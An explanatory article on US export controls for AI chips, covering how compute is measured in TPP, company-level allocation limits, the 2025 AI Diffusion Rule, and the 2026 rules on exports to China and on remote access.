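# Limits on how companies may allocate their computing capacity under AI export controls

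## What is a compute allocation rule?

A compute allocation rule limits how a company may divide its computing capacity among locations, customers or uses. "Compute" here means the capacity of the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence. Most export controls on these chips instead limit how many may enter a country. The bluntest version is a country cap, which limits the total chip performance that one country may receive or hold. A cap of 50,000 chips applies in the same way whether one firm owns them all or twenty firms share them, and whether they are used to forecast the weather or train a chatbot.

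An allocation rule applies to a company rather than a country. It can bind a firm in a country that is far below its cap, and it does not by itself reduce the number of chips in the world. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models such rules, assumes that installed compute grows regardless of the rule and that the rule changes only how much goes to each category of use.

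### Chips, clouds and licences

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple multiplications at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design that engineers first developed to render images. The American company Nvidia accounts for around 70% of global chip sales, according to the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's designs. Companies install thousands of chips in data centers, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another. SpaceXAI, which has one of the largest fleets, will have close to 1.44 million GPUs once the 660,000 it is adding are running, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026).

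Many users of AI chips own none and instead rent them over a network from a cloud provider, which typically bills by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). Export lawyers call this remote access. It complicates any control that works by stopping goods at a border, because the customer, the chips, and the chips' owner can be in three different countries.

The two main uses of AI computing capacity are training, which creates or changes a model by passing large amounts of data through it, and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. The same hardware can do both, and NVIDIA advertises its H100 chip, the usual basis for comparison in this field, for each. The distinction between training and inference does not match the one between research and business, because a laboratory that uses its own models to write code or generate training data is running inference to build its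 next model. Proposals to restrict research therefore usually refer to external inference, which is inference for customers outside the company that developed the model.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a specific item to a specific recipient. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules for goods with both civilian and military uses and decides on licence applications. Its rules also cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. For AI chips, the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduces it requires applicants to submit a purchase order and state the total performance of the shipment, and BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the quantity on the order. This procedure suits a country cap fairly well because BIS can add up the amounts it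 has licensed, but BIS learns much less from it about how the buyer will divide the chips among its customers two years later.

A licence requirement can depend on the recipient's nationality as well as the destination. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that exporters need a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the subsidiary receiving them is elsewhere. The guidance traces this requirement to November 2023. The requirement applies to companies that receive chips, so it does not cover those that only rent them. BIS (2026) cited this gap when it announced a rule on remote access in November 2026, explaining that data centers in third countries offered a way around the restrictions on physical shipment.

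### Measuring compute

Chips differ too much in power for a simple count to serve as a legal limit. US rules therefore use total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defined in the Federal Register (2023) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate takes two numbers, multiplies them and adds a third, and the 2 in the formula follows the industry's habit of counting that as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. Its presence in the formula stops a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. BIS's own example is a chip at 4,800 TPP, the level at which its main control on AI chips began: 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits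 reach it, and so do 600 trillion at 8 bits.

For the H100, NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that exploits zeros in a model's numbers and, as NVIDIA explains in its description of the chip's architecture, doubles the standard rate. BIS counts only dense calculations, without the technique, so the advertised figure has to be halved:

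1,979 ÷ 2 ≈ 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP.

The 8-bit figure leads to the same place (3,958 ÷ 2 × 8). Where the results for different bit lengths disagree, the highest counts.

Regulatory thresholds are easier to picture in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total TPP. A limit of 12 million TPP is about 760 H100-equivalents. In the Federal Register (2026), BIS set an upper bound of 21,000 TPP per chip, or about 1.3 H100-equivalents, for chips eligible for case-by-case review for China.

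TPP is a theoretical peak and does not account for memory, which often determines how fast a model runs in practice. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* calls the H200 "essentially a memory-heavy version of the H100 chip", and the two have the same processing performance. A company under a TPP ceiling could therefore replace every H100 with an H200 without using any more of its allowance. BIS seems aware of the problem, at least for single chips, because the January 2026 rule sets a bound on memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

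### Three kinds of limit

A location limit restricts where a company places its compute. For example, a cloud provider, Alder, might be barred from keeping more than 10% of its chips in any one foreign country. A customer limit restricts who can use the compute. Alder might be barred from renting more than 5% of its capacity to companies from listed countries. A purpose limit restricts what the compute is used for. A laboratory, Birch, might be barred from using more than 20% of its chip-hours for AI R&D, the development of more capable models.

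A single chip can fall under location, customer and purpose limits at once. If Alder owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese retailer that runs a customer-service model, the chip counts towards Malaysia under the location limit, towards China under the customer limit, and as inference under the purpose limit. If Alder moves the chip to Texas, it counts towards the United States under the location limit, but its treatment under the other two limits stays the same.

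Enacted export rules have mostly used location and customer limits. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave certain approved companies their own allocations of TPP in a host country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that these did not count against the country's allocation. BIS declined to enforce the rule and has since largely rescinded it. The November 2026 rule is a customer limit. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. Purpose limits, which restrict how a company divides its compute among uses, are still mostly proposals, such as the minimum shares for external inference and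 safety research in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

The idea that governments could steer AI by deciding who gets compute predates these rules. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, named "allocation" as one of three things that control over compute makes possible, alongside seeing what developers do and enforcing rules against them. They described four uses for it: favouring beneficial projects, redistributing access among and within countries, changing the overall pace of progress, and pooling chips in a joint international project. To change the pace, a government could set a quota on annual chip production, or buy most new chips for a "compute reserve" and sell or lease them at a rate it judged safe. They acknowledged drawbacks, including higher prices and the great power held by whoever runs the reserve,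 and disagreed among themselves about which mechanisms were desirable. They also called allocation a blunt tool, since it depends on knowing in advance which users will do good or harm. In most of their schemes, the government divides compute among companies and projects, whereas an allocation rule as meant here lets the company divide its compute but restricts the result. The closest they came to such a rule was a suggestion to reserve a fraction of existing capacity, at subsidised prices, for the Global South.

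### What a rule has to specify

A company can't comply with a limit such as "no more than 20% for research" unless the rule also defines the numerator (what counts as research), the denominator (20% of what), the unit, and the measurement period.

The numerator is easy to measure for a location limit, because a chip is in one place at a time. A customer limit requires a definition of the customer that accounts for subsidiaries and resellers, and the US rules use the headquarters of the ultimate parent company. A purpose limit is harder to measure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that enforcement needs a meaningful distinction between inference, safety research and capability research, and a single experiment may belong to more than one of these categories.

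The choice of denominator can matter as much as the percentage. In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider exports of certain chips to China, provided that a product's shipments to China and Macau total no more than 50% of its shipments to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register). This rule limits a seller's shipments rather than an owner's compute, but the same arithmetic applies to both. A seller that ships 100,000 chips to American customers may ship up to 50,000 to China, or a third of the combined total. If the limit were 50% of combined shipments, the same seller could ship 100,000 to China.

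Idle chips raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, of which 600 serve customers, 200 do research and 200 are unused. Research takes 20% of its installed capacity but 25% of the capacity in use. If the law counts installed capacity, the company can increase the amount of research it may do by buying chips and leaving them unused. This would be expensive, though perhaps not for a company that expects to need the chips next year anyway.

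A regulator can measure the stock of compute, in TPP or H100-equivalents, or its use over time, in chip-hours or total operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) links the operations a customer has performed over a period to limits for a single training run, and the capacity available at a given moment to caps on what a cloud company provides. Existing proposals for international agreements use both kinds of measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds thresholds in four, expressed variously as total operations, operations per second and, in one case, 16 H100s.

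A limit on stock slows a large training run without forbidding it, whereas a limit on total operations forbids any run that exceeds the limit, however long it takes. An H100 at its 16-bit peak performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a training run of 10^25 operations, a threshold that appears in several of those proposals, takes about 2.8 million chip-hours. A company could do it with 10,000 chips in 12 days or with 1,000 chips in just under four months. Real runs take longer because they fall short of the peak.

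A limit on use must also specify the period over which use is measured. If Birch may spend 20% of each year's chip-hours on research, it can use all its chips for a training run for 73 days and do no research for the rest of the year. If it uses one year's allowance at the end of that year and the next year's allowance immediately afterwards, it can train for 146 days without a break. A monthly limit would cut the longest run on all its chips to about twelve days. A limit that applied at every moment would hold research to a fifth of the chips, but it would also stop a company from running extra experiments on chips that sit idle at night while its customers sleep.

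The last choice is whether to set the limit as a share of a company's computing capacity or as an absolute amount. A share grows with the company. If Birch has 100,000 chips and a 20% ceiling on research, it may use 20,000 for research, but once its fleet has grown to 500,000, it may use 100,000. Because the industry is expanding so fast, a constant share only delays when a company reaches a given amount of research compute. An absolute limit doesn't grow, but it affects companies very unevenly. A ceiling of 20,000 chips doesn't constrain a firm that has 15,000. The November 2026 rule uses an absolute amount, 12 million TPP, which is around 0.05% of the capacity of a fleet of 1.44 million chips, even if every chip in that fleet were no better than an H100. Whether the law sets a minimum or a maximum matters less, because a floor of 70% for external inference is also a ceiling of 30% on everything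 else.

### Owners and renters

A compute allocation rule depends on knowing whose compute a chip counts as, which is often unclear. BIS has acknowledged that different parties may own a data center, guard it, own its chips, manage the chips' digital security, and have access to the computing. AI laboratories also rent a great deal of compute. For example, Anthropic signed a $45 billion compute agreement with the data center company Nscale in August 2026, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*.

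Suppose Alder owns 100,000 H100-equivalents and rents 40,000 of them to Birch, which owns none. Alder's other customers are banks and shops that do no AI research. Birch uses 30,000 of its rented chips for research and 10,000 to serve its own customers. A new law limits AI R&D to 50% of a company's compute.

If the law counts the compute a company owns, Alder is at 30% and complies. Birch owns none, so its denominator is zero and the law does not cover it, even though it is the only firm in the example that is building new models. If the law counts the compute a company uses, whether owned or rented, Birch is at 75% and in breach. To comply, Birch could move 10,000 chips from research to serving customers. It could also rent another 20,000 chips and use them all for customers, without shrinking its research, if it can find enough customers.

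Counting by ownership also leaves a loophole for companies that rent chips. A laboratory that did nothing but research could rent 10,000 chips from each of three providers of Alder's size, and its research would account for no more than 10% of any provider's chips. Counting by use closes this loophole, but the regulator then needs to know what a company does on chips it does not own. The chips' owners can supply part of this information. Sastry and colleagues note that providers that bill by the chip-hour already track how much compute each customer uses. Those records would give the regulator Birch's total compute use, which is the denominator, but not how many chip-hours went to research.

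## How did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule combine country caps with company limits?

The AI Diffusion Rule capped the total chip performance that most countries could receive through companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not vetted. Large cloud providers that BIS had vetted instead faced limits on where they could build, based on a count of the chips each one owned. BIS published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the Federal Register on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no company had to meet the limits.

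### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any destination in the world unless an exception applied. The requirement covered chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more, as well as chips with a dense design rated at 1,600 TPP or more. BIS then treated destinations differently according to how much it trusted them.

The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland. BIS chose places whose governments had acted against diversion (the resale or smuggling of chips to forbidden users) and whose firms would, in its judgement, use advanced AI to further interests they shared with the United States. Companies in this group could buy chips without a licence if they first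 certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent outsiders enough computing to train the most advanced models. The exception excluded firms with a parent company based outside the group, so a Brazilian company still needed a licence to buy chips for a data center in Germany.

Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran, were at the other end. BIS kept its existing rules for them, including the presumption that it would deny their applications.

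Every other country fell into a middle group that included India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. The country caps applied only to this group.

### The country cap and the exemption for small orders

For each middle-group country, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the licensed chips reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents, and deny further applications after that. The cap was a single total for 2025 to 2027. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, and a chip that broke, went missing or left the country freed its share of the cap.

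The cap was the same for every country subject to it, regardless of population, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could receive as much as Iceland, with about 400,000. A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100%, to roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS created a list for countries that had given these assurances, but it was empty when published.

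Smaller buyers could avoid the licensing process. A company in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, if it certified to the seller that it was still under that limit. BIS planned to count only licensed TPP towards the country cap, so these orders would not have counted.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, pointed out that a buyer could exploit the exemption by setting up several shell companies and collecting an allowance for each. BIS had partly foreseen this and defined the buyer as the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so subsidiaries of one parent shared a single allowance. But sh
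ell companies with separate owners on paper would each have had their own. Thirty of them could have imported about 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country cap allowed in three. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed cutting the exemption to around 300 H100-equivalents and then doubling it each year for three years as chips improved.

### Universal and national validated end users

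Companies that wanted more than the cap allowed had to become validated end users. BIS approves such a company in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each order. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into a universal and a national version.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the allied group. A single approval let them build data centers anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries. In return they accepted location limits, which BIS expressed as shares of the company's total compute. If *T* is that total, *M* the part in the middle group as a whole, *mᵢ* the part in any single middle-group country *i*, and *U* the part in the United States, the limits were:

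- *M* ≤ 0.25 *T*
- *mᵢ* ≤ 0.07 *T* for every country *i*
- *U* ≥ 0.50 *T*, for US companies only

A universal validated end user therefore had to keep at least three quarters of its compute in the United States and the other allied countries. The 50% minimum applied only to companies headquartered in the United States, although the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as applying to every company with universal status. A French or Japanese provider could have kept all its chips in its own country.

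The total *T* was the combined TPP of all chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned and that were above the control threshold. Older and weaker chips did not count, and neither did chips the company rented from others. If one company owned the chips in a data center and another operated them, both needed approval.

National status was open to companies, including American ones, from anywhere except the embargoed countries and Macau, though BIS attached "certain limitations" that its preamble did not explain. A company needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Each approval came with an absolute allowance that grew on a published schedule. The allowances below are cumulative, so each figure includes the chips already installed.

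| Period | Allowance per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
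| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

BIS derived these numbers by estimating how large a cluster of chips the most advanced models would require over the next three years and setting the allowance about twelve months, or one generation, behind that estimate. It gave no comparable explanation for the 25%, 7% and 50% limits on universal validated end users.

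### Why approved companies did not use up the country cap

In its FAQ, BIS gave the example of a "company ABC" that starts without special status. Chips ABC receives under ordinary licences count against the host country's cap. Once ABC becomes a national validated end user, it no longer applies for licences and has its own allowance, separate from the country's. Chips that go to universal validated end users do not count against the country's cap either.

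Approved companies' chips did not count toward the country cap, partly because BIS measured the cap by adding up licences, which approved companies did not need. BIS also wanted the cap to encourage companies to apply for approval. Unapproved companies in a country had to compete for the same 50,000 H100-equivalents, and a company could avoid that competition by agreeing to security measures and inspections. If approved companies had counted toward the cap, one large American provider could have left nothing for local firms.

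So the cap did not limit the total number of chips in a country. BIS stated that several national validated end users could operate in the same country, each with a full allowance. In a country with a cap of 50,000 H100-equivalents, three of them could have had a total of 960,000 in 2027.

The rule was less clear about how the cap applied to an American firm without special status that wanted to build in, say, Malaysia. One clause gave a presumption of approval to applications from any company based in the allied group. The next clause applied the cap to any shipment to a middle-group country. Such a firm seems to fall under both clauses, and only the example of company ABC suggests that its chips would have counted against Malaysia's cap.

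### A provider with one million chips

Suppose an American cloud provider with universal status owns one million H100-equivalents. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It may place up to 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country there, so it would need at least four countries to place the full 250,000. It can put the remaining 250,000 in the United States or any other allied country.

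This provider could install 70,000 H100-equivalents in one country, which is 40% more than the 50,000 cap on all of that country's unapproved buyers together, but less than the 100,000 that the country could have obtained by negotiating a doubled cap. The 7% share exceeds the ordinary cap for any company with more than about 714,000 H100-equivalents. BIS had fixed the cap until the end of 2027, so the difference would have widened as these companies grew.

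The percentages also tied a provider's expansion abroad to its expansion at home. If the provider has used its full 250,000 and wants to add 10,000 chips in the middle group, its total must grow by 40,000 chips. The other 30,000 must go to the allied group, and at least 20,000 of those must go to the United States if the provider is already at its 50% minimum. To add 7,000 chips in a country where it has reached the 7% limit, it must add 100,000 chips overall.

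A company could also have exceeded its limit by retiring chips elsewhere. If the same provider retired 100,000 old chips in Texas, its total would fall to 900,000 and its middle-group share would rise to 27.8%, even though it had not moved any chips. The regulation barred companies from transferring or installing more than the permitted share, but it did not specify whether a company that exceeded the limit this way had to remove chips or only stop adding them.

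The limits on universal validated end users look tight compared with those on national ones. In 2027, a national validated end user could have installed 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country, regardless of how few it owned elsewhere. A universal validated end user would have needed a fleet of about 4.6 million to install that many in one country.

### Conditions, reports and restrictions on training

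An applicant for either status had to show that it had no ties to the militaries or military intelligence services of concern to BIS, and that its supply chain did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies. Its data centers had to meet the security standard that the US government applies to its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies also needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

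The reporting requirements would have let BIS check the percentages. Every February 1 and August 1, an approved company had to account for its chips facility by facility, including those it had bought but not yet installed and those it had lost, broken or resold. A universal validated end user had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips from one country to another and 180 days' notice before the first shipment to a new data center. All approved companies had to keep records for five years and admit inspectors. BIS could punish violations by revoking a company's status in one country or worldwide.

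BIS would have learned a good deal from these reports about where chips were, but less about who used them. National validated end users had to submit lists of their customers but did not have to report how much compute each customer received. Universal validated end users did not have to submit regular customer lists. National applicants also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby.

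BIS restricted what approved companies could do with their compute through a prohibition rather than a percentage limit. The prohibition covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose weights the developer had not published. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output, so anyone who copies them has, in effect, copied the model. BIS exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold would rise as open models improved.

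Approved companies could not train such a model, even in part, in a middle-group country, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company based outside the allied group. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, was allowed if it used no more than 25% of the original training operations. Inference was unrestricted. An American provider could therefore run its best model in Malaysia for Malaysian customers, but it had to train the model in an allied country.

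The prohibition mattered because the quantity limits could not have had the same effect. An H100 running at its peak 16-bit speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. The provider in the example could place 70,000 chips in one country, which together would finish in about 17 days, or perhaps twice that at realistic speeds.

An approved company could store the weights of these models anywhere in the allied group. In the middle group, it could store them only in facilities that a company from the allied group owned or operated, and only with additional security. BIS also required a licence to export such weights to any country. It made an exception for recipients from the allied group and applied a presumption of denial to everyone else.

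### The case for the rule

BIS argued that sending powerful models abroad, or the chips to make them, raises the risk of theft and diversion wherever they go. It also argued that the rest of the world will not benefit from AI unless foreign companies can obtain chips in large quantities, and that American developers may themselves need large clusters abroad to stay ahead. A ban would have addressed only the first concern and unrestricted export only the other two, so BIS proposed to keep the largest clusters and the most advanced weights in places where it considered the risk low, and to let ordinary trade continue elsewhere. It added that a staged release would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the technology spread.

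In the week the rule was published, RAND Corporation researcher Lennart Heim analysed it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). He described its aims as seemingly competing: to maintain the lead of the United States and its partners, manage security risks, and spread useful technology. In his account, the rule pursued all three by using compute as leverage. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy similarly saw a compromise between control, promoting American exports, and bargaining power over countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing.

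The company percentages make most sense given where cloud providers would otherwise build. CSIS, a Washington think tank, observed in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that these firms build where power is cheap, obstacles are few and governments offer incentives, and that such places are not always reliable partners of the United States. A country cap would not have addressed this very well, because a firm could have filled one country's cap after another and ended up with most of its chips abroad. The 25% limit prevented that. The Carnegie Endowment noted that universal status still let American firms invest heavily in most of the world without applying for a licence each time.

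Smuggling was another argument for a global rule. When the Biden administration extended controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly to stop diversion to China, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected further country-by-country controls to shift it again, perhaps to India or Latin America. If a rule had covered the whole world from the start, BIS would at least not have had to keep extending controls to new countries as smuggling moved.

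### Objections

A limit that grows with a company's size favours large companies. At 7%, a provider with a million H100-equivalents could put 70,000 in one country, while a provider with 10,000 could put 700 there, fewer than the small-order exemption already allowed. A new firm wanting to build its first large data center in Brazil would have gained nothing from universal status. The security requirements also favoured large companies, since guards, audits and certified systems cost a small firm proportionally more.

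The drafters addressed this at least partly through national status, whose allowance did not depend on a company's size. But it required an arrangement between the United States and the company's government, and experience suggested that such arrangements would come slowly. According to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, the Biden administration took months to help broker a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and it never reached a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates. If other negotiations had gone the same way, the large American providers could have expanded for a year or more while their local competitors waited.

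The sorting of countries caused predictable resentment. CSIS compared the middle group to passengers "stuck in coach". India and Israel complained about being left out of the allied group, which included only ten of the European Union's 27 members. Defenders could answer that few countries would have reached the cap soon, since most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents, but Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected India to reach it quickly. They also criticised BIS for never mentioning that a country could move up to the allied group, which made the ranking look permanent. They proposed keeping the groups but admitting more countries to the top one, including Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the whole European Union. This seems right to the extent that the complaints were about rank, because BIS could have moved countries up without changing the limits on companies.

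Critics also argued that the restrictions would help foreign competitors, who would fill the space American suppliers left and eventually match them, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Their case grew stronger one week after BIS announced the rule, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. The release shook American confidence that the country could stay ahead, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, called the restrictive approach "compute containment" and instead recommended diplomacy backed by American leadership in compute.

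However, the rule also gave companies a reason to avoid advanced Chinese chips, because a company that wanted approved status could not use them. The appeal of a supplier with no caps or inspections might still have been stronger, depending on how many good chips Chinese firms could have exported, but the rule did not last long enough to test this.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy raised a narrower objection to the 7% limit. They thought it would have added little to national security beyond the security requirements and the 25% limit, and they wanted companies to choose their own locations within the overall total. But without the 7% limit, the provider in the example could have put all 250,000 of its middle-group chips in one country, giving that country's government considerable power over them. The security requirements included a plan against seizure, but it would have offered little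 protection from a government that controls the police and the electricity supply. Still, the rule's reasoning does not show why the limit should have been 7% rather than 10% or 15%.

### Non-enforcement and rescission

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The compliance date was 48 hours away, according to Kharon, a company that sells data on trade and sanctions risks. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

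Commerce did not issue the simpler rule, and the old one remained in the regulations for the next eighteen months. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only initiated a rescission, and GAO agreed that this was not a final action. But according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary of the decision, the instruction not to enforce the old rule did count as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, and BIS had not sent it to Congress.

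BIS submitted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation", and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). In the middle of the year, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described the Diffusion Rule as neither formally rescinded nor enforced.

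BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the rule that introduced controls on remote access. Morrison Foerster reported that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule's provisions, including several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. BIS kept the exception for companies that manufacture or store chips before sale and its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Neither provision limits how a company divides its chips among countries.

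## Which limits do the 2026 US export rules set?

BIS adopted two rules in 2026 that affect how companies allocate AI chips or computing power. The January rule lets a seller export certain chips to China only in proportion to what it has sold in the United States. The November rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center abroad that provides more than a fixed amount of compute to Chinese companies. Neither rule restores the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on shares of a company's fleet.

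### Which chips a seller can apply to export to China

Until January 15, 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny any application to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. BIS gave two examples of chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 (about 15,800 TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second) and AMD's MI325X (about 20,900 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second). BIS seems to have set both limits just above the MI325X's figures. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, is well over the TPP limit. Figures from IFP, a Washington think tank, imply that the Blackwell B200 has around 2.3 times the processing performance of an H200, or roughly 36,000 TPP.

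Under case-by-case review, BIS can still refuse an applicant that meets every condition. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. On paper, a Chinese cloud provider therefore had a better chance of buying H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Kuala Lumpur. Before export, an independent American laboratory must also test a sample of the chips in the United States and confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states.

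### The 50% ratio

The January rule contains one numerical allocation limit. For each chip model, the seller must show that

*C* ≤ 0.5 × *A*,

where *A* is the total TPP it has shipped to customers in the United States for use there, and *C* is the total TPP exported to China and Macau. The count of American shipments starts when the model first went on sale to commercial customers and ends on the date of the application.

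Suppose a seller has shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers. *A* is then about 9.5 billion TPP, and *C* may reach half of that, or 300,000 chips. If 250,000 have already gone to China, the seller can apply to export 50,000 more. After that, it can send one more chip to China for every two more it ships to American customers.

Because the ratio applies model by model, a seller can't use sales of its newest chip to justify exports of an older one. When American customers eventually stop buying the older model, its export allowance for China stops growing. Chips that an American cloud provider installs in Malaysia don't raise the allowance either, since only use in the United States counts.

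The ratio can limit exports at very large volumes. By January 2026, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which IFP equated with the compute of about one lab the size of OpenAI. To fill all those orders under the ratio, Nvidia would need to have shipped more than four million H200s to US customers.

The ratio only governs how a seller divides its output, so Chinese buyers can use their chips as they like. One company could buy all 300,000 chips in the example and use them all to train models. The ratio doesn't set a fixed quantity for China either, because the allowance doubles if American sales double. BIS said it wanted to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The ratio roughly does that for a single chip model, but it doesn't count chips that China makes, smuggles in or rents abroad.

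### Protecting American supply

Two other conditions could stop exports well before a seller reaches 50%. The seller must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, existing or new, for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. Foundries such as TSMC make chips to other companies' designs, and the seller must also certify that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States.

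Memory may be the scarcer input. The H200 and the B200 use the same kind of high-bandwidth memory, and IFP calculated that if suppliers could not make more, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Because the B200 is more powerful, the United States and other customers would lose 1.7 times as much processing performance as China gained. This is an upper estimate because memory makers can expand production over time.

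Different companies run the memory plants and the foundries, so such a memory shortage might not breach the foundry condition. It would breach the condition on delays if an American customer had to wait longer than normal. But when the whole market is short of chips, long waits become normal, and a seller would have some grounds to argue that exports to China had not caused them.

### Screening and remote users in the January rule

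Many buyers of AI chips rent them out, so BIS also requires information about the buyers' customers. The seller must obtain a description of how the buyer screens its users and pass it to BIS. The seller must also confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and no company on certain US blacklists, will get access to the chips over a network. Finally, it must list any intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela.

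If the buyer is a cloud provider, the conditions also cover model weights trained on the chips. The seller must verify that the provider and its customers will get BIS's agreement before giving those weights to anyone the application did not disclose.

The list of remote users names them but doesn't show how much computing capacity each will rent. BIS could learn that an internet company and a university both plan to rent from the same provider, but not that one of them will take 95% of the chips. The seller also has to vouch for the conduct of its customer's customers inside China, where it has little means of checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* criticised the H200 policy as ambiguous and difficult to enforce.

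### From shipments to customers

While BIS was setting conditions on H200 exports to China, Chinese companies could rent stronger chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology described remote access as the "path of least resistance" for companies that could not import the hardware. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Erich Grunewald (2026) estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably made up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

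BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is aimed at this business and took effect on November 19, 2026. It adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. This section is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with an item. The controlled use is supplying more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or another embargoed country.

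The 12 million threshold applies to all such customers at the data center combined. If one Chinese company rents 500 H100s there and another rents 300, the data center is over the threshold, even though neither customer is alone.

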